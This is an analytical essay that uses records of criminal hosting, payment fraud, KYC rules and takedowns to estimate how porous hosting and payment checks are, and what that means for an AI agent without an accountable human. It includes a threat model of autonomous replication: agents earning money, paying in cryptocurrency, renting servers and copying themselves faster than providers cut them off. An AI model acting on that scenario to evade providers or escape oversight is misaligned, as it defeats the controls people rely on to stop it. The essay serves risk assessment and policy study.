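# Cybercrime as evidence on how well hosting and payment companies stop anonymous users, and what it implies for AI agents

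## The checks that an anonymous buyer of computing power has to pass

Hosting companies rent out computers over the internet by the hour or month, and payment companies process the payments. Both check their customers to some degree. Criminals have tried for about two decades to get past those checks without giving their names, because spam, fraud and extortion all run on servers that someone has to pay for. Court files, seized business records, payment statistics and academic experiments provide a good deal of evidence on how often they succeeded, for how long and at what price.

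An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on its own. It can browse the web, run code and buy services. Today's agents nearly always have an accountable human behind them, meaning an identifiable person or company that others can bill, sue or arrest for what an account does. Some researchers worry about an agent that has none, because its maker walked away or lost control of it. Such an agent would still need a computer to run on and a way to pay for it. The cybercrime record is also evidence on whether the lack of an accountable human would stop the agent from getting them.

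*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gave an early definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation". An AI system capable of it can make money, buy more computing power, install itself on new machines and drop a strategy that fails. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) divided the buying stage into opening an account with Amazon's cloud service, paying for a virtual machine (a rented slice of a server) and copying the model onto it. Segerie reasoned that if a graphics chip rents for a dollar an hour, much depends on whether the agent can continuously earn that much. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the host refuses the agent's payment.

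*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places agents on a four-level scale. An agent at the second level earns enough to cover its model, tool, server and transaction costs, but its host can still shut it down by closing the one account it runs in, however much money it has. The paper calls this a choke point. More broadly, a choke point is any service that an actor cannot do without and whose provider can refuse the actor or cut it off, such as hosting or card processing.

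Criminals with every reason to hide have rented servers and paid for them year after year. One reading is that a capable agent presumably could too. Qu and colleagues lean this way, and think control by cloud companies and governments affects how common such agents become, not whether they exist. The other reading is that criminals get through only with human help, at small scale and for a time. For example, someone shows their face to a camera for them, or acts as a money mule, receiving criminal money in a bank account and passing it on. A reply to Segerie's post similarly argues that rogue agents would live "at the fringes of human society" and would also have to fool the police once they spent large sums.

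Under both readings, some unidentified buyers get past the checks. The readings differ on how often this happens, how long those buyers keep the service and how cheaply they get it.

### The order of the checks

The first check comes at sign-up, when the host asks for a name, an email address, usually a phone number and a payment method, and software scores the application for risk within seconds. Much of the score depends on information the applicant didn't type in, such as the device fingerprint and the network address. A device fingerprint is a set of browser and hardware traits that a site uses to recognise or judge a visitor's device, and the network address indicates roughly where the visitor is. Applicants can buy tools to fake both. An anti-detect browser presents false device fingerprints, and a residential proxy routes traffic through household internet connections so that it appears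 to come from them. Some hosts also run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies the customer's identity before or during service, often from an identity document.

Next the host tests the card or other means of payment. An account that passes can usually start only a few machines, because hosts cap what a new customer may run. The large cloud companies often allow a new account few or none of the advanced chips that AI models need until the customer has a history of paid bills or justifies a request for more. Hosts also monitor for signs of abuse such as cryptojacking, which is mining cryptocurrency on stolen or unpaid computing power. A new account that runs its chips at full capacity from the first hour attracts attention. A language model working around the clock might use its chips in much the same way, but so do many honest customers.

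Complaints arrive later and from outside. A bank whose customers received phishing emails, or a security firm that traced an attack, writes to the host that controls the network address, and the host warns the customer, suspends the account or does nothing. The response depends largely on the host. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers, knowingly allow abuse and help customers withstand complaints. Some own few machines and resell servers from an upstream provider, usually a legitimate hosting company, so a complaint may have to pass through a reseller with no interest in acting on it. Complaints also miss any account that bothers nobody, which could include an AI agent renting a server to do paid work.

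Identification by police is the last check, and it may never happen. Investigators collect records from the host, the bank and the phone company, usually under a court order, and try to link them to one person. This can take months or years, by which time the server is long gone. The check works by deterring people with the threat of arrest, and one difference between AI agents and criminals is that an agent can't be arrested.

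A criminal can also get computing power without buying it, either through a botnet, which is a set of hijacked computers controlled remotely, or by using stolen logins to another customer's cloud account. Both routes let the criminal avoid signing up and paying. Neither is much evidence of how well hosts screen buyers, but both limit what the screening can achieve.

### How a card payment works, and why the bad news comes late

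A card payment for a server involves five parties, and it runs like this:

1. The cardholder types the card details into the merchant's page. The merchant is the hosting company.
2. The merchant sends the details to its own bank, usually through a payment processor.
3. The merchant's bank passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which routes it to the issuing bank, the one that gave the cardholder the card.
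4. The issuing bank checks that the card is live, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the purchase does not look like fraud. Its yes or no travels back along the same path in a second or two.
5. Over the following days the money moves. The issuing bank pays through the network, the merchant's bank credits the merchant less fees, and the charge appears on the cardholder's statement.

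In step 4, authorisation, the issuing bank confirms that the card is valid. It does not know whether the person using the card is the cardholder, unless the purchase includes an extra step in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm by app or code. This allows card-not-present fraud, in which someone uses stolen card details to buy online or by telephone. Banks still approve most requests, which is sensible because only a small share of card spending is fraudulent.

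A chargeback corrects a fraudulent card payment by reversing it after the cardholder or the issuing bank disputes the charge. The issuing bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant and usually adds a fee. Cardholders often don't notice the fraud until they read a statement, and the big card networks generally allow around 120 days to dispute it. For online payments, the merchant usually bears the loss.

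Suppose someone opens a hosting account with a stolen card on 1 March and runs machines until the host's monitoring software shuts them off on 5 March. The cardholder sees the charge on a statement in early April and calls the bank, and the chargeback reaches the host in mid-April, about six weeks after the machines ran. A furniture shop that doubts an order can delay delivery for a few days, but a host can't recover computing power once it has been used. Many cloud companies make the problem worse by, in effect, lending to strangers. They take a token charge at sign-up and bill for the actual usage at the end of the month.

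A chargeback cannot stop the use that caused it, but the host learns to refuse the same card or device next time. The losses also give the host a reason to spend money on the earlier checks.

Qu and colleagues expect agents to avoid cards altogether. An agent has no identity as a natural person and would struggle to open a bank account, but it can control a cryptocurrency wallet just by holding the keys, and a growing number of services sell model access and servers for cryptocurrency. These payments involve no issuing bank, so the host doesn't face chargebacks. That benefits the host but also removes much of its commercial reason to care who is paying, so the main remaining reason to check is legal.

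### Who has to verify identity

American banks have had to run customer identification programs since 2003, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). The test is whether the institution can "form a reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, as quoted in a discussion of newer proposals in Mondaq's *FinCEN And Banking Agencies Propose New Customer Identification Program Rules*. On paper, the rules also make it hard for customers to hide behind a company. Since 2018, a bank has had to identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of a business customer, plus one person who runs it, and obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number for each, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). In November 2026, the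 Treasury proposed letting banks repeat these checks less often, but not dropping them.

The duty to identify customers is weaker outside banking. According to Mondaq, federal law exempts money services businesses, which transmit or exchange money without being banks, from the identification programme, although most of them run one anyway. In June 2026 US agencies proposed to extend the programme requirement to issuers of stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that track the value of a currency. National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) notes that an issuer would verify only the customers who deal with it directly, not everyone who later holds a token. The agencies thought it would be nearly impossible for issuers to identify every holder.

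A bank verifies the identity of its own customer, who may not be the person renting the server. When someone pays for a server with a stolen card, even a perfect check by the issuing bank identifies only the cardholder, who is the victim.

Hosting companies mostly have no duty to verify who their customers are. The closest the United States has come to a general requirement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the Commerce Department proposed in January of that year, three years after the executive order behind it. It would make American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage and networks, verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal was partly a response to foreign resellers of American cloud services, which, Mondaq notes, generally do not track who their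 customers are.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that a host can only tell foreigners from Americans by asking Americans for proof too. The host would also keep each foreign customer's name, address, phone number, card number or wallet address, and the time and IP address of every login. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had not presented clear evidence that the rule was needed or would work. It is reasonable to ask for such evidence for any identity check, and doing so amounts to asking for figures on how often anonymous users get past it.

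The proposal seems not to have become a final rule. AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a text from March 2025. It is unclear whether the department has formally abandoned the proposal.

The US government has since adopted a narrower rule. The Commerce Department had advised for years that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but in November 2026 it issued an interim rule that partly changes this. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows the chips will be used to give companies from China and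 certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. This creates a kind of know-your-customer duty, but it is aimed at foreign companies that rent hundreds of chips, and someone who rents one server for a week falls far below the threshold.

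Some other countries have stricter rules for hosts. A 2022 order from India's computer emergency response team requires data centres, cloud companies and virtual-server providers to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers and keep them for at least five years. China requires real-name registration for network access. A buyer can avoid one country's rules by renting in another.

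### Putting numbers on porosity

Four quantities measure porosity. The pass rate is the share of attempts by unidentified or fraudulent users that a check lets through. Survival time is how long a fraudulent or abusive account or server runs before the provider cuts it off. Cost per attempt is what the buyer spends on one try, successful or not. Scale is how much computing power the buyer gets before being cut off.

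The first two combine in a simple way. Let *a* be the number of attempts a day, *p* the pass rate and *T* the average survival time in days. Then *a* × *p* new accounts open each day. If *N* accounts are running and each lasts *T* days on average, about *N*/*T* of them close each day. The number settles where openings equal closures, which gives

*N* = *a* × *p* × *T*

This is known in queueing theory as Little's law. With 20 attempts a day, a 25 percent pass rate and a survival time of 4 days, 20 × 0.25 × 4 = 20 accounts are running at any time, even though the host rejects three in four attempts and shuts every account within days. The 25 percent might come from two checks in a row, with half of the attempts passing sign-up and half of those passing payment.

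Halving either the pass rate *p* or the survival time *T* halves *N*, but the buyer can make up for it by trying twice as often. The main limit is then the cost of the attempts. If each attempt costs *c*, keeping one account alive costs *c*/(*p* × *T*) a day on top of the rent. With an invented price of $6 an attempt, the buyer in the example pays $6 per account per day, a quarter of what Segerie's dollar-an-hour chip would cost to rent. If survival falls to half a day, the figure rises to $48, twice the rent, so a check that lets many attempts through can still make the business unprofitable.

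When an agent copies itself, each new copy can make its own attempts. If each copy makes *b* attempts a day, a fraction *p* of them pass, and a copy survives for *T* days, then it produces *b* × *p* × *T* successors, and the population grows when that product exceeds one. Qu and colleagues express the same condition as a requirement that copies start faster than providers take them down. At a 25 percent pass rate and 4 days' survival, each copy would have to make more than one attempt a day and earn enough to pay for them.

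The formula gives an average, and it is accurate only if the rates hold steady. For example, a host that notices the same card or device behind all 20 accounts can close them in one afternoon. The formula also measures the number of accounts, not their computing power. Twenty accounts with one small machine each could send a lot of spam and still be useless for running a large AI model.

No single kind of evidence supplies all four quantities. Ground-truth data, meaning records from inside a criminal business, can give prices, survival times and sometimes the number of servers in use. Takedowns and prosecutions give scale and duration, but only for the cases that someone noticed (detection bias). Traces of malware on servers help with survival time, but may cover only the attempts that succeeded or lasted (survivorship bias). Payment statistics come closer to a pass rate for stolen cards,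 and market prices for ready-made accounts indicate the cost of an attempt. Only audit studies, in which researchers pose as customers, and controlled tests of bot detection count both failures and successes, as a true pass rate requires.

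## Criminal hosting seen from inside and from outside

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down a bulletproof host called MaxiDed, seized its servers and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators later got the company's customer database running again and gave researchers access to it. The resulting paper, *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019), was the first study of a bulletproof host based on comprehensive ground-truth data.

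The records run from January 2011 to May 2018. They include 56,113 server packages (each a machine configuration offered at a set price), 14,702 server orders, about 64,600 payments in and out, and 26,562 support tickets. They don't include MaxiDed's live chats or what it paid its staff.

A criminal company has reasons to keep false books, so the researchers compared the database with outside records. Police had wiretapped the customer system for over two years before the raid, and the seized data matched what they had intercepted. The database contained every package shown in the Internet Archive's copies of MaxiDed's web shop. For more than 50 packages, the cost price in the database matched the price on the upstream provider's own website.

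The payment data matched outside records less well. Over ten days the database recorded 31 payments through WebMoney, an online payment service, and the researchers could match only 17 of them to WebMoney's records. They don't explain the other 14. The database also had internal errors, with 2.9 percent of server orders referring to packages missing from the catalogue. The researchers traced most of these errors to 2011 and 2012, when the business was new. Errors of that size hardly affect results based on thousands of later orders.

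### A marketplace that left the risk with the customer

MaxiDed was a company in Dominica that advertised openly on the web and stated which kinds of abuse it allowed. It got every machine and internet address from upstream providers, and nearly all the servers meant for abuse came through 14 outside merchants whom the customers never saw.

A merchant first found a server that a legitimate host was selling, often on the host's public auction page, and listed it on MaxiDed at a higher price. The merchant also ticked which of twelve kinds of abuse they would tolerate, from sharing pirated films to scanning the whole internet. The merchant rented the server from the host only after a customer had paid MaxiDed in advance. MaxiDed kept 20 percent. If the host shut the server down because of complaints, the customer got no refund for the remaining days.

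This arrangement limited the host's identity checks, which at most covered the merchant and not the customer two steps away who used the machine. One merchant who passed could serve many customers. Two merchants listed 89 percent of the abuse-permitting packages and made 70 percent of the sales, so the business depended on those two being able to keep renting. But the database can't show how often merchants passed the checks, because it doesn't record the applications that hosts rejected.

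About 6,800 customers bought servers over the seven years, and two thirds of them bought one that permitted abuse. Before the raid, one of the researchers posed as a customer in MaxiDed's live chat and asked for a server for malware, spam and botnet control. The administrator said that MaxiDed kept such offers off its public list, and sent several.

### Plenty of servers at a modest markup

The merchants got their servers from 394 upstream providers. Fifteen of these hosted half of the abuse-permitting servers that MaxiDed sold, and 57 hosted 80 percent.

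Despite that concentration, Noroozian and colleagues doubt that the police could have cut off the supply by calling the 15 companies. Only five of the 15 supplied both of the leading merchants, so no host seems to have offered anything special, and one merchant alone rented from 276 hosts. But nobody tried cutting off all 15 at once, so it's unclear how expensive and difficult it would have been to replace them.

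Supply far exceeded demand. Customers bought only 3,066 of the 14,931 packages that permitted abuse, about 20 percent. This is slightly weaker evidence of excess supply than it seems, because a merchant could easily copy a listing from a host's website, and an unsold listing did not mean an idle server. Better evidence comes from the merchant who specialised in the riskiest servers. The researchers plotted when each of this merchant's servers was running at its ten most-used hosts from 2015 to 2018, and found no period without active servers, even for the kinds of abuse that draw the most complaints.

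Prices were lower than researchers had expected. The median virtual server cost $25 a month without permission for abuse and $35 with it, a 40 percent markup. For a dedicated server, which is a whole physical machine, the medians were $95 and $146, a 54 percent markup. Packages in the riskiest class cost a median of $174, about three and a half times the $50 median for packages that allowed no abuse. These medians cover the whole catalogue rather than matched machines, so better hardware may explain part of the difference.

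A customer who wanted a small server for something the host would forbid paid around $10 a month extra. That is very little for avoiding the host's sign-up process, especially as it also covered MaxiDed's fee and the merchant's profit.

### How long the servers lasted

MaxiDed recorded when each server started and stopped, and why. Noroozian and colleagues sorted the servers into five classes, each server by the riskiest activity its package allowed.

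| Riskiest activity allowed | Servers | Median lease (days) | Cut off early | Median prepaid days lost when cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 4,831 | 91 | 15.7% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | 1,437 | 92 | 18.2% | 23 |
| Chained VPNs, dedicated file-sharing servers | 2,834 | 90 | 23.0% | 28 |
| Gambling, link spam, counterfeit medicines, ignoring copyright complaints | 3,792 | 61 | 19.6% | 13 |
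| Internet-wide scanning | 558 | 46 | 15.4% | 3 |
| Spoofing (traffic with forged source addresses, used to flood a target) | 804 | 31 | 19.2% | 6 |

Hosts cut off about 20 percent of the abuse-permitting servers before the lease ran out, and at most 23 percent in any of the five classes. The rest ran for as long as the customer had paid for, and many customers then extended their leases.

Servers that did not permit abuse fared only slightly better, at 16 percent. The support tickets show that this was because some customers bought the cheaper package and abused it anyway. The administrators disapproved of this because those customers should have bought the more expensive package. The 16 percent therefore does not measure how often hosts cut off honest customers by mistake.

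Customers dealt with the risk mainly by paying for less time at once. The median lease was about three months for file sharing but one month for spoofing. Customers could also buy more protection. When one complained that a server had gone down even though MaxiDed knew what it was for, the administrator offered to switch it back on for an "abuse fee" of $300.

The spoofing class shows what these rates mean over a longer period. Suppose a customer takes twelve leases in a row, each of 31 days, and each has the same 19.15 percent chance of an early cut-off regardless of what happened to the others. The chance of getting through all twelve without one is

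(1 − 0.1915)¹² ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. An uninterrupted year is unlikely. But the expected number of cut-offs is only 12 × 0.1915 ≈ 2.3. If each costs the customer the median of 6 prepaid days, that makes about 14 days out of 372. At the class's median price of $174 a month, the lost days are worth roughly $77 over the year, against rent of $2,088.

The time offline could be even shorter, because a customer can order a replacement as soon as the old server goes down. One package on MaxiDed's site promised delivery within 24 hours, or 48 for a Windows machine. At that speed, two or three cut-offs a year would mean a few days of downtime, plus the work of moving. A spammer who keeps a copy of everything elsewhere would barely notice, but a website whose visitors know it by one fixed address might lose them.

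The 8 percent figure depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably wrong. A noisy customer presumably gets cut off repeatedly, while a discreet one is left alone. In the extreme case where hosts always cut off the same fifth of customers and never the rest, about 81 percent would get through the year without interruption. The average of 2.3 cut-offs does not depend on independence, but in this case that fifth would have twelve each and the rest would have none.

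The table does not give a survival time, because 6,483 of its 14,256 servers stopped when the lease expired, and no one knows how much longer the host would have tolerated them. As a crude estimate, if the risk of a cut-off were the same every day, 19 percent in 31 days would correspond to an average survival time of about 146 days. However, a constant risk would also put the typical cut-off around the middle of the lease, with some 15 days lost, and the actual median loss was 6 days. Cut-offs that late in the lease fit a process in which complaints take weeks to build up and the risk to a server rises the longer it stays in place. The true average is then probably shorter than 146 days, though still months or many weeks.

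These servers probably lasted longer because they were paid for. The customer had paid MaxiDed in full, and MaxiDed had paid the merchant, so there was money to pay the host. A host that is paid on time and gets no chargeback has only complaints to alert it to abuse. Chargebacks can also expose accounts opened with stolen cards, so the MaxiDed figures don't apply to those accounts.

### Losing PayPal and making little money

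MaxiDed tried 23 ways of taking payment. WebMoney brought in $1.49 million of its $3.4 million in revenue, and bitcoin brought in $1.32 million. The other 21 together brought in $0.58 million.

Payments through PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed during 2015. The company restricted PayPal to certain groups of customers and had given up on it by early 2018. Bitcoin payments had taken off at the end of 2013, and MaxiDed added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. Noroozian and colleagues interpret these changes as a response to pressure from payment companies. That is plausible, but their evidence is the timing of payments in MaxiDed's books, with nothing from PayPal itself. They also think WebMoney could have stopped the business in its early years, when MaxiDed had few alternatives. By 2018 bitcoin was close to overtaking WebMoney.

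MaxiDed made little profit. Over seven years it took in $3,395,444 and paid $3,114,825 to merchants and upstream providers, which left $280,618, or about $40,000 a year, to cover wages, office space and equipment. Its annual profit before those expenses fell from about $278,000 in 2013 to $7,000 in 2016, and in 2017 it lost $306,000.

Noroozian and colleagues conclude that a small rise in costs might have made MaxiDed unsustainable, and they suggest raising criminals' costs as one of the few remaining ways to disrupt such a host. The idea is reasonable, but their data weakens it. MaxiDed's operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed, never paid its bills and ran up a debt of $399,123. Over the same years it made a profit of about $4.4 million. The researchers speculate that MaxiDed was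 worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business. If so, the owners could have absorbed a considerable rise in costs, and they apparently did accept heavy losses in its last two years.

Most of the merchants sold almost nothing. MaxiDed paid them $1.59 million in total, but their profits are unknown because its books don't include what they paid hosts.

### How far one firm stands for the rest

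MaxiDed was unusually large for a bulletproof host. At the time of the raid, it offered 2,921 hosting packages that permitted abuse. Noroozian and colleagues compared it with five sellers from earlier research that were still in business, and the largest of those offered 55. A small host that finds a few trusted clients by word of mouth might charge much more and protect them much better. Such a host is also harder to catch, so studying only a firm that the police caught introduces a bias.

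Some of the findings are about MaxiDed, and others are about the companies it bought from. The markup, unsold stock and thin profits resulted from competition among merchants on one platform and could easily differ elsewhere. The 394 upstream providers were ordinary hosting companies that dealt with the public, so another buyer would also have found them as willing to rent as the merchants did, and as slow to act on complaints, which took them weeks. The findings about these providers matter most for judging whether hosting works as a choke point.

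The MaxiDed data stops in May 2018, however, and hosts may have become stricter or faster since. MaxiDed's general approach still seems to be in use. According to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*, an overview from a threat-intelligence company, criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers and blend into legitimate hosting networks. The overview is evidence that the method is still common, but it doesn't support any particular figure for lifespan or price.

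### Searching for the servers from outside

Most researchers studying criminal hosting have had no seized business records to work from. Their main alternative is to look for groups of internet addresses that behave suspiciously. Public registries, called WHOIS, record which organisation holds each block of addresses. A host that passes a block on to a reseller is supposed to record that there too, so a criminal reseller should show up as a small block of suspicious addresses inside a respectable network.

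Alrwais, Liao and colleagues built a detector on this principle in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2017). They first established that the problem lay with legitimate hosts. In July 2016 they took about 30,000 addresses from a commercial blocklist, a list of addresses or domain names that security companies have linked to abuse. Only 50 of the addresses belonged to networks with reputations bad enough to count as bulletproof.

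The detector scored each block on 14 features, such as its age, the reputation of the host, and how quickly domain names came and went on it. The researchers trained it on 891 blocks that Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, had tied to criminals, and 818 that belonged to large hosting companies. When run on registry snapshots from December 2015 to August 2016, it flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks, and 50 providers accounted for more than half of the blocks. MaxiDed's supply was similarly uneven, with a few heavily used hosts and hundreds of others.

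In cross-validation, the detector classified labelled blocks that the researchers had held back from training. It caught 98 percent of the criminal ones, and only 1.5 percent of its alarms were false. It did much worse on a more realistic test. The researchers spent $1,155 on servers from bulletproof sellers, and these servers, along with free trial addresses, led them to 21 blocks. The version of the detector behind the figure of 39,000 flagged only a third of these. Some of the misses may have been correct, since one criminal customer in a large Amazon block doesn't make the whole block criminal. But the labelled blocks were also the most blatant cases, as Alrwais and colleagues acknowledge, so 98 percent is surely too high an estimate of what the detector catches in practice.

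In the same project, the researchers applied to two legitimate hosts as a reseller under an invented name and address, and both accepted them within days. One host confirmed a phone number by text message, and the other made a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. Two attempts, made around ten years ago, are too few to estimate a pass rate, but they suggest how the merchants on MaxiDed managed to rent from so many hosts. One of the criminal sellers, by contrast, asked the researchers why they didn't speak Russian, decided that they were security researchers and returned their bitcoin payment within minutes.

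### Where the records contradict the outside view

The detector works only if hosts record their resellers. Noroozian and colleagues checked whether they do, using MaxiDed's servers. They chose 22 reputable upstream providers, the ones most likely to keep proper records, and looked up ten abuse-permitting servers at each. For 76 percent of the servers, the registry had no record of the address being passed to a reseller or anyone else. None of the remaining records pointed to MaxiDed. The share of servers with no recorded reseller could well be higher at less careful hosts.

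The findings of the two studies may be compatible. When Alrwais and colleagues bought reseller packages, both hosts entered them in the registry. But most of MaxiDed's merchants seem to have had no reseller agreement and to have rented machines one by one as ordinary retail customers. So the detector may detect resellers fairly well but miss these merchants almost entirely. In that case, the 39,000 blocks cover only one kind of criminal hosting, and it isn't possible to say what share of the total they make up.

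Detection is also slow. For blocks that turned bad during the study, the detector needed 130 days on average to gather enough activity. Data centres that rotated their blocks dropped them after an average of 121 days, and MaxiDed's customers typically paid for between 31 and 92 days at a time, depending on the type of abuse. Many of the servers would therefore have been gone before an outside observer was sure, without anyone having stopped them.

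Prices also look different from outside. Alrwais and colleagues collected offers from underground forums and found that a virtual server for running a botnet cost $250 a month on average. MaxiDed's median price for a virtual server that permitted abuse was $35. Part of the gap arises because the forum offers were for botnet servers, while much of MaxiDed's catalogue was for file sharing. The forum sellers also promised to keep customers online, whereas MaxiDed mostly sold permission and left customers to handle the rest themselves. Noroozian and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the term "bulletproof hosting" with "agile abuse enabler", which is more accurate but has not caught on.

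Email providers and browsers use blocklists to block spam and dangerous websites, and a listing can also prompt a host to act. In 2017, MaxiDed's customers used 906 internet addresses and 3,573 registered domain names. PhishTank, which collects reports of phishing, listed 18 of the domains, and Google Safe Browsing listed 71. Spamhaus listed 696, almost a fifth, but only 40 of the addresses.

Noroozian and colleagues call this a disappointingly small fraction of the abuse. The numbers don't quite establish that, because the totals include everything on the servers. Many customers were streaming films or running VPNs, which wouldn't belong on a list of phishing sites, and some were doing nothing wrong. The lists caught a larger share of actual phishing and malware than the raw ratios suggest, but nobody knows how much larger. The lease records are better evidence of weak enforcement, because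 they show directly that hosts left four in five abuse-permitting servers running until the end of the lease.

### Adverts and domain names since 2023

More recent evidence from outside covers how criminals advertise servers and where they host their websites. In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026) analysed 1,116,071 messages posted in 167 criminal communities on Telegram between January 2023 and March 2025. They labelled 261 messages by hand and used them to train a simple text classifier, which classified 18.6 percent of all messages as adverts for infrastructure, such as hosting, remote desktops or bulk email systems. Of these adverts, 37.7 percent described the service as bulletproof, as did 62 percent of those for hosting.

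The trade is busy, but the count covers messages, not servers or sellers, and one seller may post the same offer every day. The researchers found 2,010 advertising identities behind the 207,244 adverts, and those identities aren't necessarily separate people. The classifier also makes many mistakes. When the researchers checked messages from communities outside its training data, 78 percent of those labelled as infrastructure adverts were labelled correctly, but only 41 percent of those labelled as general hosting were.

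A single community carried 50.3 percent of the adverts, but 562 different identities advertised there, and some of the busiest also posted elsewhere. Ricaldi and colleagues point out that removing a Telegram community would make sellers harder to find and to trust but would not affect their servers. They also stress that they measured claims of resilience, not resilience itself. For comparison, MaxiDed's customers lost about one server in five before the lease was up, even though the company openly sold tolerance of abuse.

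Domain names show criminal hosting from the victim's side. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared on the scanning service VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and that at least five security products had flagged as malicious. They judged that attackers had registered 89 percent of these themselves and that the rest belonged to legitimate sites that had been hacked.

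For the attackers' own domains, the median time from registration to first detection was 60 days, and 30 percent were detected within a week. Time to detection differs from survival time because a domain may sit unused for weeks before an attack, and detection doesn't take it offline. The sample also has a detection bias, since it contains only flagged domains.

Attackers evidently had little trouble buying domains in bulk. On one day in February 2026, a single registrar (a company that sells domain names) sold 2,168 domains that later turned out to be malicious. Mashood and Nabeel report that 78 percent of the attackers' domains were bought in batches, but they count any five malicious domains sold by the same registrar on the same day as a batch. A large registrar could easily sell five domains to five unrelated criminals in a day, so the 78 percent probably overstates how much of the buying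 was coordinated.

The study also counted how many of the domains pointed to each network. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, had the most, with 587,784. A network that the study identifies only by its number, AS398823, had 523,395, and Amazon had 218,808. Criminal hosting may have moved partly from hundreds of small companies to large ones such as Amazon, which rents out servers. But Cloudflare often only passes traffic on to a server elsewhere and conceals that server's address. The websites behind its domains could be with any number of ordinary hosts like the ones that MaxiDed's merchants used, and an outside observer can't tell which. The counts therefore don't show whether a few firms could now stop most criminal hosting.

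## What happened after hosts were seized or sanctioned

The hosts behind MaxiDed cut off its servers one at a time, but police, governments and network companies sometimes cut off a whole criminal host at once. Researchers can treat each such case as a natural experiment, comparing activity before and after a change they didn't make. If criminals can easily replace the host, the volume of spam or attacks that ran on it should soon recover, and otherwise it should stay low for a long time.

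These comparisons usually lack a control group, so researchers can't tell what would have happened in the same weeks if the host had kept running. They may mistake a seasonal fall for an effect of the police action, or ordinary growth for a recovery.

### McColo and the return of spam

McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, rented servers to the people who controlled several of the largest spam-sending botnets. Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two network companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet, cut it off without a court order on 11 November 2008, after Brian Krebs, then a Washington Post reporter, asked them about it. Worldwide spam fell almost at once, by between half and three quarters depending on the estimate.

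By March 2009, Google's email-filtering service Postini was measuring about as much spam as before the cut-off, so the interruption had lasted around four months. McColo came back online through another carrier, but that carrier soon dropped it too. The spammers recovered without McColo because the cut-off had removed their control servers but not the hijacked computers that sent the email.

The size of the fall shows how heavily spammers depended on one company. MaxiDed's merchants later spread their servers so widely that no single disconnection could have hurt them as much.

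### Two waves against DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks by subscription, from a few dollars a month. The FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized booters' domain names in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They had unusually good data, partly because some of them had helped the police choose targets.

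The researchers ran the page that visitors to seized domains landed on, and it logged 20.7 million requests. They also watched the booters' Telegram channels for new addresses. They had four separate counts of attacks. Two came from Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of decoy servers that imitate the machines attackers misuse. The third came from alerts at customers of NETSCOUT, a network-security company, and the fourth from the running totals that booters publish to attract buyers.

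The first wave of seizures took 49 domains from 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Of the 48 booters, 25 returned, after a median of 19 hours and a mean of 66, and 23 did not. In the second wave, police seized 13 domains from 11 booters, and all 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

The return rate may have risen from 52 to 100 percent because the operators most likely to quit had mostly done so after the first wave, rather than because seizures had become less effective. Nine of the eleven sites had already returned once. Their operators had also had practice, and the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site was one hour for these nine, compared with eight hours for the sites that returned after the first wave.

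The seized sites could replace their domain names more easily than their customers. They had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the first wave of seizures, and their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues estimated the loss at 80 to 90 percent, but the number of attacks fell much less.

| Source of the count | Attacks a week, before and after the first wave | Fall estimated by the model | 95% confidence interval |
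|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| NETSCOUT alerts (UDP attacks only) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5% to 20% |

UDP is an internet protocol that booters commonly exploit. The last two columns follow from the paper's regression, which models the logarithm of the expected weekly count as a sum of a trend, seasonal terms and a term for each police action. A coefficient *β* on the police action therefore multiplies the expected count by e^*β*. For Hopscotch, *β* was −0.4991, and

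e^(−0.4991) ≈ 0.61

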